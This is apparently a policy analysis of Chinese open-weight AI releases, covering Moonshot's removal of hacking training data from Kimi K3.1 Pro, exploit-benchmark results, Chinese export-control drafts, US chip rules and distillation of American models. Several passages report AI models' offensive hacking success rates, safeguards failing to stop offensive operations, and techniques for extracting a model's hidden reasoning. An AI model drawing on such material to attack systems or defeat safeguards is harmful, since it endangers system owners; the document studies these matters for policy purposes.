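Moonshot chose to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself weaker at hacking. The model had steadily become better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as Moonshot scaled up the additional training that turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this improvement to security material in the general data used in the middle stage of training and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

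Moonshot then compared the model with a version trained without these cuts. Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the software's usual defences switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores.

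| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot's cuts removed about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's gain over K3, reducing it from 57.2 points to 47.7. They also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

A rough calculation shows what this means for an attacker. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

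1 − (1 − p)^k

The published model's 81% in three attempts corresponds to a success rate of about 42% per attempt, and the stronger version's 90.5% to about 54%. At 42%, four attempts would succeed 89% of the time and five 94%, so an attacker could make up for the cuts with one or two more tries. Extra attempts would help less than this on real tasks, because they differ in difficulty and a model that fails on a hard one may keep failing, but the cuts still slow attackers down more than they stop them.

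K3.1 Pro's scores don't mean that it can break into four out of five real systems. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but when the US and British AI safety institutes tested it in July on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, it never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. In the institutes' 32-step simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. K3.1 Pro did much better than K3 on Moonshot's own test, so the July results probably understate what K3.1 Pro can do.

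Removing the data still makes more sense for an open-weight model than relying on refusals. NIST found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. A model that never learned a technique can't reveal it when someone removes its refusals. Someone could teach it the missing skills, as Z.ai's additional training of GLM-5.2 shows, but they would need suitable tasks and enough computing power to retrain such a large model.

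Moonshot almost certainly decided on its cuts before China published draft export controls on some AI hacking tools, because it made the cuts during training and the draft appeared only about a week before the launch. This is some evidence that Moonshot acted independently, although it may have known that rules were coming.

### Whether any lab has a threshold for withholding

Moonshot's explanation of these cuts is the closest thing to a stated threshold. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro by saying it trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months.

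That standard is relative, so it rises whenever a closed lab releases a better hacking model. If Anthropic released one in January, Moonshot could publish a slightly weaker one in April without breaking its principle, however dangerous both were. A fixed threshold, such as the ability to attack a power grid unaided, would not move. Moonshot's principle also covers only hacking, so it would not stop the company from publishing a model unusually good at designing pathogens.

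It is also unclear which closed models Moonshot counts as public. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest hacking models only to registered organisations. If Moonshot counts those models, it could give everyone hacking abilities that American labs give only to approved users. If it doesn't, tighter American restrictions would lower the capability level at which Moonshot has to withhold a model.

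Z.ai has a more formal obligation because it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under its earlier name Zhipu, at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The signatories agreed to define the levels of risk they consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. The GLM-5.3 delay shows that Z.ai will wait for safety testing. Z.ai said the model's abilities had grown faster than expected, but that explanation doesn't specify what test result would make it withhold the next model permanently.

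Safety could also give several labs the same reason to withhold weights. Moonshot and Z.ai both saw their models' hacking ability rise as they scaled up similar training, and other labs that train this way will probably see the same. Several could then delay or withhold a flagship model within a few months of one another, without consulting each other or being ordered to by the government.

For now, competition works against that. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download, scored higher than the weakened Kimi on Moonshot's own test. An attacker who found K3.1 Pro too weak could instead use DeepSeek's model, which needs only a fifth of the memory.

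## What the Chinese government can stop

All nine labs on the roster operate under Chinese law, so the government could stop any of them from publishing weights, whoever owns them. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed export controls on the largest and strongest Chinese AI models and ordered companies to register before sending such technology abroad. The proposal would make approval nearly automatic for open-weight releases. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Tencent have published weights since the registration requirement began.

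### From private talks to a public draft

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that the closed-door talks on foreign access to advanced Chinese models began in June 2026. The Ministry of Commerce led them, and the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part.

According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, the ministry wanted to keep Western buyers from acquiring China's advanced technology and star start-ups. It discussed two limits with the companies, one on moving important training data overseas and one on letting foreign users download model weights. The second would have ended open weights for foreigners, but the labs could still have sold foreign customers access to the models as online services.

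RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) summarises a 7 July Reuters report on possible licences for both open-weight and closed models. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reported that the curbs could also apply to models the labs had not yet released, but it was unclear when or whether they would take effect.

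That same month, however, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The speech doesn't bind the ministry, but it made a ban on open weights awkward to announce soon afterwards.

A group of legal scholars proposed a three-tier compromise that had no official standing. Basic tools would need only light registration, controls would tighten with each tier, and the most capable future models would stay inside China.

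The talks did not stop the summer's releases of Kimi K3, the largest Qwen3.8 and GLM-5.3. Alibaba and Z.ai were in the talks, so they knew what the ministry was considering when they released their flagships.

The companies also helped shape the rules. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an explainer from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, quotes two lawyers from the Dacheng firm in Beijing who took part in the discussions. They said the ministry kept revising the AI criteria over several months and adopted many of the companies' suggestions. The lawyers now want clearer instructions on how to comply.

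### The draft catalogue

The proposal would amend the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which China has revised several times since 2001. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the catalogue as one of three main documents listing China's export-controlled goods and technologies. Companies may not export technologies on its prohibited list, but China Daily notes that they can export those on its restricted list with a licence.

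MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026), issued jointly with the science ministry, would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. It would prohibit 14 of them and restrict the other 26.

The AI items cover much more than large models. The prohibited ones include technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and AI agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, also lists some methods of designing stacked AI chips among the prohibited items. The restricted items include AI-assisted searches for software flaws and agents above a certain performance level.

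The draft would prohibit the export of models trained on China's "core data", the legal category for data most important to national security, and restrict the export of models trained on "important data", the next category down. Both rules would apply to models of any size.

On the day of the announcement, a MOFCOM spokesperson explained how the ministry would treat the different ways of taking a restricted model abroad. The table lists the rules that would apply once the catalogue is final.

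| What the company does | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Offers the model through an API, website, app or other online service | No control |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No control |
| Shares technology already public through open source or papers | No control |
| Publishes the technology as open source for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
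| Installs the model on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

The spokesperson said automatic licensing would essentially let companies export as soon as they file. Companies would still need a licence, and the ministry would know about each release before it happened.

Under the draft rules, a lab would need an ordinary licence to install a model for a foreign bank, but publishing the model's weights would qualify for automatic approval. Once published, the model would be outside the controls, so the lab could install it for the bank without an ordinary licence. Unless the ministry closes this gap, the draft gives labs a small reason to publish.

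The ministry can stop an open release only by withholding a licence before the weights are published. After that, the model counts as public technology. Kimi K3 and every other model published before October are already outside the controls.

### The registration duty

The licensing rules are a draft, but companies have had to register since 16 October, the day MOFCOM published the announcement. The registration requirement covers the technologies listed in the draft and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also applies to exports that were already under way on 16 October.

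A company must register in any of four situations:

- It transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
- It licenses technology held in China for use abroad.
- A foreign party becomes the technology's owner or actual controller.
- MOFCOM requires registration in some other case, by issuing a notice or a similar instruction.

An open-weight release fits the licensing situation best, because the licence published with the weights permits people in other countries to use them. The registration form fits less well. It has fields for the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected value, but a lab that publishes weights doesn't know who will download them and charges nothing.

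Each company decides whether its technology is on the list. The announcement does not describe officials approving or rejecting registrations, which makes registering closer to giving notice than to getting a licence. But a company may not export until it has registered, so if the ministry stopped accepting registrations, lawful releases would stop.

### When the final catalogue is likely

The comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministry was probably still working on the final version in early December, since previous revisions took much longer than three weeks after comments closed. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes a draft from 2 January 2025 that became final on 15 July. The revision before that took about a year, from the end of 2022 to 21 December 2023. At those speeds, the AI rules would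 become final between late April and October 2027.

The ministry may also soften the October proposals. According to the law firm Han Kun, the final version of the 2023 revision narrowed or clarified several new entries on advanced technology after companies commented, and it cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134. But China now sees AI as more of a contest with the United States than it saw those technologies then. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the proposals as the latest move to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to that competition.

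Automatic licences are still a proposal until the final version takes effect. A lab that releases weights this winter only has to register.

### Which models meet the tests

The explainer by 玉渊谭天 gives three examples of the draft's numerical limits: more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, and capability at the level of the global top ten. Meeting any one of them is probably enough for a model to be controlled, because a rule that required all three would cover almost nothing that Chinese labs publish today.

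Parameter counts are public, so the size limit is the easiest to apply. Training compute takes some estimating. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens with about 40 billion active parameters. That comes to roughly 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifteenth of the limit.

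Most labs don't disclose how many tokens they used, but the formula also gives the number that would bring each model up to the limit.

| Model | Total parameters | Over 2 trillion | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Yes | 160 trillion |
| MiniMax M4 (weights promised) | 2.74 trillion | Yes | 250 trillion |
| Largest Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | Yes | 175 trillion |
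| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | No | 400 trillion |
| Hy4 | 774 billion | No | 330 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | No | 420 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | No | 1,040 trillion |

Kimi K3.1 Pro would have needed nearly six times as many tokens as GLM-5 to reach the compute limit in ordinary training. Moonshot also used a lot of reinforcement learning on it, which the formula leaves out, so the model may be closer to the limit than the table suggests. The other models are probably well below the limit. Mixture-of-experts designs keep training compute low relative to a model's total size, so Chinese models reach the size limit much sooner than the compute limit.

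That leaves three models over the size limit, from Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba. *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8 at 3.5 trillion parameters instead of 2.4 trillion, but either figure exceeds the limit. Ant Group's and StepFun's best models, which the table omits, have about 600 billion parameters or fewer.

A model's size is a poor guide to whether it is worth controlling. Alibaba's small Qwen3.8-Flash-Next slightly outscores the company's largest Qwen3.8, so the size limit covers the weaker model. Labs can also deliberately stay under the limit. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and a lab could build its next flagship with 1.9 trillion with little loss in performance.

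The top-ten test is harder to avoid and harder to predict, because the result depends on which ranking the ministry uses. Kimi K3.1 Pro would avoid it if the ministry used Agent Arena, where it came thirteenth, but not if it used Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it came first. If the ministry counted only each company's best model, Moonshot and MiniMax would very likely be in the top ten, and Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai might be too.

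A ranking also changes without any new decision by the ministry. When American labs release better models, Chinese ones drop down the list, so a model that needs a licence in January might not need one in April. If American labs stopped releasing new models to the public, Chinese models would move up the list and more of them would need a licence, just when the rest of the world needed them most.

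The item on searching for software flaws could matter even more. The draft does not make clear whether a general model that is good at hacking, as Z.ai's and Moonshot's are, counts as flaw-finding technology or only as a large model. If officials decided that a model's ability to write exploits made it a tool for generating malicious code, its export would be prohibited, and automatic licensing would not help.

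### Releases since October

According to 玉渊谭天, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, and had released their technology as open source and licensed it for use overseas. Registration therefore took them at most six days. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration did not open foreign markets to the company.

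The explainer does not name the models. The most likely are DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, since both companies had published those weights by 27 October. Both models have far fewer than 2 trillion parameters. Perhaps the companies thought the top-ten test or one of the other AI items applied. Or perhaps they registered to be safe, since registering unnecessarily only takes a few days, while a lab that wrongly decides it is exempt breaks the rules. If other labs also register to be safe, the ministry will hear about many more releases than its numerical limits require.

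Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test, because that model is clearly over the size limit. Moonshot launched it a week after the duty to register began and published the weights twelve days later, on 4 November. In July, before the duty existed, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launch, so the rule delayed the K3.1 Pro weights by at most about a day, and probably not at all.

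Tencent followed on 20 November with Hy4. Z.ai and MiniMax have yet to publish the weights of GLM-5.4 and M4. M4 is the next obvious test because it exceeds the size limit and is level with the best open-weight model in the world. If its weights appear by January, registration is probably still a formality. A long delay would be ambiguous, because MiniMax also has commercial reasons to wait.

### A formality or a switch

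The releases themselves are the main evidence that registration is a light formality. Four labs have published weights, including one whose model is over the size limit, and none waited noticeably longer than labs did in the summer. The draft also names open-source releases as a case for automatic licensing, which the ministry didn't need to do if it planned to block them. The spokesperson said that companies would remain free to export the vast majority of AI technology, and the analysts quoted in Global Times argue that companies can still export restricted technologies if they follow the rules.

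Some of this evidence comes from state media, which have an interest in reassuring foreign customers. But the weights are online, which anyone can check.

The argument that the government has a switch rests on what the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) could do next. MOFCOM could withdraw automatic licensing by changing a few lines of the catalogue. It can act without warning, as it did when it put the registration duty into effect on the day of publication. The open-ended fourth situation lets it extend that duty to other kinds of export by notice. The draft also controls the transfer of models while leaving online services unrestricted, a distinction officials would need for the plan they discussed in the summer.

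The 玉渊谭天 explainer itself partly supports this view. Most of it reassures readers, but it also describes export management as a national capability that can be used for "targeted interception" (定向拦截), which means identifying and cutting off particular transfers that threaten national security.

China has used the catalogue this way before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, MOFCOM added content-recommendation technology to the restricted list. The rule was general, but it was widely understood to be aimed at the TikTok sale. A sale that included TikTok's algorithm then needed Beijing's permission.

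Targeted interception doesn't work on open weights, however. Officials can refuse to let a company license a model to an American defence contractor, but to keep open weights from that contractor, they have to stop the company from publishing them at all. That would also cut off the countries China wants to supply, which may be one reason the draft is so lenient on open source.

How many labs the switch would stop depends on how the ministry used it.

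| Action | Labs it would stop |
|---|---|
| Refuse licences to models over 2 trillion parameters | Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, for their largest models only |
| Refuse licences under a broad top-ten test | Probably the strongest five or so |
| Treat open-weight models as prohibited because of their training data | Any lab whose data falls in the category |
| Tell every lab privately to wait | All nine |

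The size rule would remove the strongest open-weight models but leave most labs free to publish, and the affected labs could release smaller models instead. The data rule could block many more releases, because a lab trains on trillions of tokens and outsiders can't check an official's claim that some of them count as important data.

The government's quickest option would be to tell a lab privately to hold a model back, which would need no rule. The summer talks were also held in private. Few labs would refuse such a request, because their executives live in China and depend on officials for much else. Outsiders would see only a delay, perhaps attributed to safety testing. The lack of a published ban is therefore weaker evidence that labs are free to release their models in China than it would be in a country where companies regularly take the government to court.

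MOFCOM has so far treated open releases as a formality, but it now has a more precise legal tool for stopping them than any it had in September. Its conduct in October and November is decent evidence of how it would treat models that trail the closed frontier by three months or more. It is much weaker evidence of how it would treat a Chinese model that led the world, because no Chinese lab has yet tried to publish one.

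### Money, ownership and security law

The government can also influence releases through the labs' funding. RANE reports that officials considered restricting investment in AI start-ups, and OODA Loop reports their concern about Western acquisitions. The registration duty already applies when a foreign party becomes the actual controller of a company's technology.

A limit on foreign money would hurt Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun most, because they depend more on outside capital than the in-house teams do and lack DeepSeek's reserves. They would keep publishing at first, but a shortage of money would leave them with fewer or weaker models to publish a year or so later.

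Moonshot is currently the lab most exposed to government pressure. It hopes to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, and a mainland company must file with China's securities regulator before listing there. If officials asked Moonshot to delay a release in the next few months, it would have an unusually strong reason to agree.

A lab could try to escape these controls by moving its technology to a foreign subsidiary, but the government has been closing that route. *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, explains that new rules on outbound investment apply the catalogue to technology that a company takes abroad as part of an investment. The rules cover outright sales, licences, technical services and technology contributed in exchange for shares. It is less clear whether the controls reach a model trained entirely outside China.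 The MOFCOM spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside the country to outside, so weights that were never in China may not be covered, though the methods used to train them may be.

According to RANE, officials discussed making the theft or leak of proprietary Chinese AI technology an offence under the National Security Law of 2015. This would deter engineers from posting the weights of a model their lab was holding back, but it would not affect releases that a lab had decided on and registered. If the government stopped official releases, leaks would be one of the few ways left for new Chinese weights to reach the world, and few people would risk a national security charge to leak them.

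### Why Beijing lets the releases continue

The government gives reasons both for restricting AI and for keeping it open. MOFCOM's spokesperson said that AI that generates malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that China must keep such technology under human control and away from hostile groups. In the same statement, the spokesperson promised to encourage open source and to make AI a source of shared prosperity.

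Diplomacy explains much of the second promise. The spokesperson offered extra help with AI exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, and promised support for developing countries that want to build up their own AI. Free weights are a cheap way to provide this help, because a lab pays for training once and any number of countries can use the result. They also help China present itself as the country that shares its technology. 玉渊谭天 contrasts China's approach with the American AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries by how much Washington trusted them, and with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive for an alliance of democracies to control the AI supply chain.

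The comparison leaves out that the United States dropped the Diffusion Rule before China published its own controls. But the US government strengthened the Chinese argument again in June 2026, when it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. As long as American labs keep their best models closed, China gains influence by keeping its own open, and it would lose some of that influence by closing them.

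The explainer also argues for publishing weights on safety grounds. Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs much less than training one, so publishing the weights lets researchers and governments outside the leading labs examine the risks themselves. This is true, but publication gives attackers the same access. The argument is also politically useful to Beijing, because it undercuts the idea that the leading American companies should decide how the world manages AI.

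Another reason is commercial. Z.ai's Li Zixuan has said that American customers won't accept a Chinese API, so the labs would lose customers if the government banned foreign downloads, even if it left their online services alone. Huawei would also lose some foreign developers who get used to Chinese models and may later buy its chips to run them.

These reasons are strongest while China is behind. A country that trails by three months gives away little that its main rival lacks, and it puts pressure on that rival's prices, whereas a country in the lead would give away its advantage. China has tended to control technologies in which it is ahead. CSET reads the battery entries that MOFCOM added in July 2025 as a sign that the ministry is confident China leads the world in them, and the new draft puts AI in the same list as solar manufacturing, another field China dominates. The spokesperson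 also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

If MOFCOM applies that logic to AI, it will become more likely to stop a release as Chinese models approach the closed frontier. A model two months behind would probably still get its automatic licence. Officials would have a much stronger reason to refuse a licence to a Chinese model that beat every model American labs had made public, or that could break into systems no other public model could.

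## What the United States can stop

The US government can make a Chinese lab's next model slower and more expensive to train, but it cannot order the lab to keep its weights private. Chinese labs do much of their training on American-designed chips, and American companies accuse some of them of also training on answers from American models. The chips and the answers both became harder to get in the autumn of 2026, and Z.ai and Moonshot now face delays to their next flagships. The US has also barred some Chinese models from parts of its government, which loses the labs customers but leaves their weights online.

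### Chips rented abroad

American exporters need a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China, but for years a Chinese lab could rent the same chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet. This was legal because the Commerce Department had, since 2009, treated computing power sold over a network as outside its export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley.

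The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as the easiest way for restricted companies to get round the export limits on physical chips. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), regulates the chips, not the rental itself. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre in any country needs a licence if they know the centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to a Chinese company or its foreign subsidiary. A licence is also needed if a centre that already has the chips later takes on such a customer.

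Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's client alert, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s.

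That is plenty for running a model but not for training one. The compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill 18 H100s, so 750 could hold about 40 copies. Training Z.ai's GLM-5 took roughly 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take 750 H100s about nine months at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. A model with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 104 billion active parameters, trained on as many tokens as GLM-5, would take nearly two years. Using 8-bit numbers could at best halve these times.

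A lab can't easily avoid the threshold by spreading one job over several sites, because the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as a unit.

BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may lose access to future chip exports. BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on shopping sites and social media. Alibaba and Tencent both run such systems, so they have a lawful reason to keep large clusters abroad. The same chips could train language models, and BIS would need a way to detect that.

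A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, and the details may change. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 would strengthen the policy's legal basis. It would give Commerce explicit power over remote access itself, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

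While restricting rentals, Washington has made direct chip sales easier. In January 2026, BIS (2026) began reviewing licence applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. A Chinese lab might therefore get permission to install H200s in Beijing while a data centre in Malaysia waits for permission to rent it H100s. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that H200 sales will help China build better frontier models. If BIS approves many of them, they could offset part of what the labs lose abroad.

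### How exposed each lab is

The rule applies to all nine labs on the roster because all are headquartered in China, but some depend on foreign data centres much more than others.

Moonshot is the most exposed. Constantin (2026), summarising a Reuters report in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, writes that the company rents computing power abroad to train its models. It has stepped up its efforts to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. European data centres need a licence above the same threshold, so moving there would help only if BIS is more willing to license them or if Moonshot stays below the threshold.

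Z.ai is better protected because it has switched on part of its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. But it isn't independent yet. One of Reuters' sources said the new rule could still delay its next flagship model, which suggests Z.ai also planned to use American chips.

Alibaba and Tencent own large cloud businesses in China but have used foreign data centres too. The New York Times has reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a site in Johor, Malaysia. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a Japanese company, Datasection. Losing access to foreign data centres would slow both companies, but they have more to fall back on than Moonshot does.

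DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia built to comply with earlier American export limits. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems, while still using Ascend chips to run the model.

Training a model is harder than running one because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, notes that hardware failures are inevitable at this scale. A company that only runs a finished model can restart a failed server without disturbing the others. Huawei's support for Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore helps Moonshot serve customers, but it doesn't show that Moonshot could train a successor on Ascend chips.

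Ant Group had more success. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that Ant had trained models on Chinese chips, including ones from Alibaba and Huawei, with results similar to those from the H800. Those models were smaller than Ant's current Ling 3.1 Flash. How much the rule hurts MiniMax, Xiaomi and StepFun depends on how much of their training they do abroad.

### Answers from American models

To distil a stronger model, a lab sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The lab's model learns most if the lab can also collect the reasoning behind each answer, because the reasoning shows a method that the model can apply to other problems.

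In September 2026, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. OpenAI said that users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. American labs have also accused Z.ai of distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the general charge, and its spokesperson attributed the companies' progress to long-term basic research and sustained investment, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

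Even if Anthropic's count of 23 million exchanges is right, copied answers could supply only a small part of a model's training text. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, the exchanges would total 46 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 28.5 trillion on which Z.ai trained GLM-5. Copied answers would be far more useful in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason, write software and work as an agent, because a few good examples have more effect there.

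*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic strengthened its defences in October. Users can no longer edit a conversation's history to expose Claude's reasoning, and older Claude models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones. A two-stage system looks for accounts that extract answers in bulk, and Anthropic says the system flags legitimate use less than 0.1% of the time. The company also cuts the quotas of suspicious accounts, bans some of them and charges for certain malicious requests even when they return nothing useful.

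By Anthropic's own measurements, these steps reduced the reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%. To extract as much as before, a lab would need 10 to 100 times as many requests, and many more accounts to send them from. Anthropic acknowledges that the defences reduce its revenue, take up engineering time and may disrupt some honest customers.

It also warned that distillation would move to less protected services unless other American companies did the same. A person familiar with Moonshot has since told Reuters that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed the company's work, and that it had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's latest models.

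Even if Google and Meta tighten their defences too, Moonshot could still learn from other labs' open-weight models, since nobody can monitor questions put to a downloaded copy. But that would do little to put Kimi ahead of those models, because it already matches the best of them.

### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

On 26 November, Reuters reported the first clear signs that these pressures were slowing Chinese labs. The report, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), relies on unnamed people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot.

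Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. Two people said it was behind schedule, and one of them blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new computing rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

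Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major models. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027 instead of January.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed labs when Moonshot published its weights. If a lab starts two months behind and releases nothing, its lag grows to about eight months after six months and about fourteen after a year. Moonshot will probably fall behind more slowly, because it also improves existing models between major versions. It released K3.1 Pro three months after K3.

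Z.ai has filled its gap in the same way. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. GLM-5.4 scored slightly higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on FrontierCode, a software test, but one test can't establish the broader claim. The release shows that a lab short of chips can keep improving an old model while it waits to finish a new one.

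The new chip rule can't be the main reason GLM-5.5 missed its November target, because the rule took effect only on 19 November. Its effects have only been forecast so far, and existing data centres have until February to get licences. The distillation defences better explain the delays to date, since sources at both companies said these defences had slowed development. However, the sources may have reasons to blame Washington for a late model. Moonshot, for example, is about to ask investors to buy its shares.

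These pressures are a common cause of delay for some labs but not all. They hit two of the four highest-ranked labs in the same season, and both expect to be late for overlapping reasons. Tencent still published the weights of Hy4 the day after the chip rule took effect, and MiniMax announced M4 two weeks after the rule. Both companies trained these models under the old conditions, so their next flagships will be a better test of whether these pressures slow them. If licences are hard to get, Moonshot will probably suffer most, while labs with their own data centres or enough Chinese chips gain ground on it.

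American pressure also works more slowly than a Chinese order to withhold weights. It can delay a model or make it weaker, but once a lab has trained a model, Washington can't prevent the lab from publishing the weights.

### Sanctions on named companies

Z.ai has been under American sanctions since 16 January 2025. Luong records that the Commerce Department added the company, then called Zhipu, to the Entity List that day. Exporters need a licence to supply a listed company with goods, software or technology covered by US export controls.

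Z.ai had the best open-weight model in January 2026 and again in June, despite the listing. It might have done even better with unrestricted access to American chips, but the listing may also have encouraged it to prepare to use Chinese ones.

The Entity List restricts what Americans sell to a company, but not what they buy or download from it, so Amazon could offer GLM-5.3 on its Bedrock service and share the revenue with Z.ai.

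Washington has not used the list against other labs over distillation. Zhou wrote in mid-October that there had been two months of speculation about a listing but none had followed. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that companies' own defences might make immediate government action less necessary. But Washington is willing to punish companies on related grounds. On 20 October China's commerce ministry protested against recent American sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets, without naming the companies.

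An Entity List designation would hurt Moonshot less than it might have a year ago, because the November rule already restricts the chips it rents. Adding Moonshot to the Treasury's main sanctions list would be much more serious, since American companies would have to stop nearly all business with it, and many foreign banks would probably do the same. That could wreck Moonshot's planned share sale. It would also create a problem for the largest American hosts of Kimi K3, because the model's licence requires them to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

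The Pentagon keeps its own list of Chinese military companies. In January 2025, it added Tencent and the battery maker CATL, which now owns part of DeepSeek. Since June 2026, the Defense Department may not sign contracts with companies on the list, but the listing doesn't stop anyone else from using their models. Companies can also challenge their listing in court. The Pentagon put Xiaomi on an earlier version of the list in January 2021 and dropped it four months later, after a federal judge blocked the listing.

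### Bans on government use

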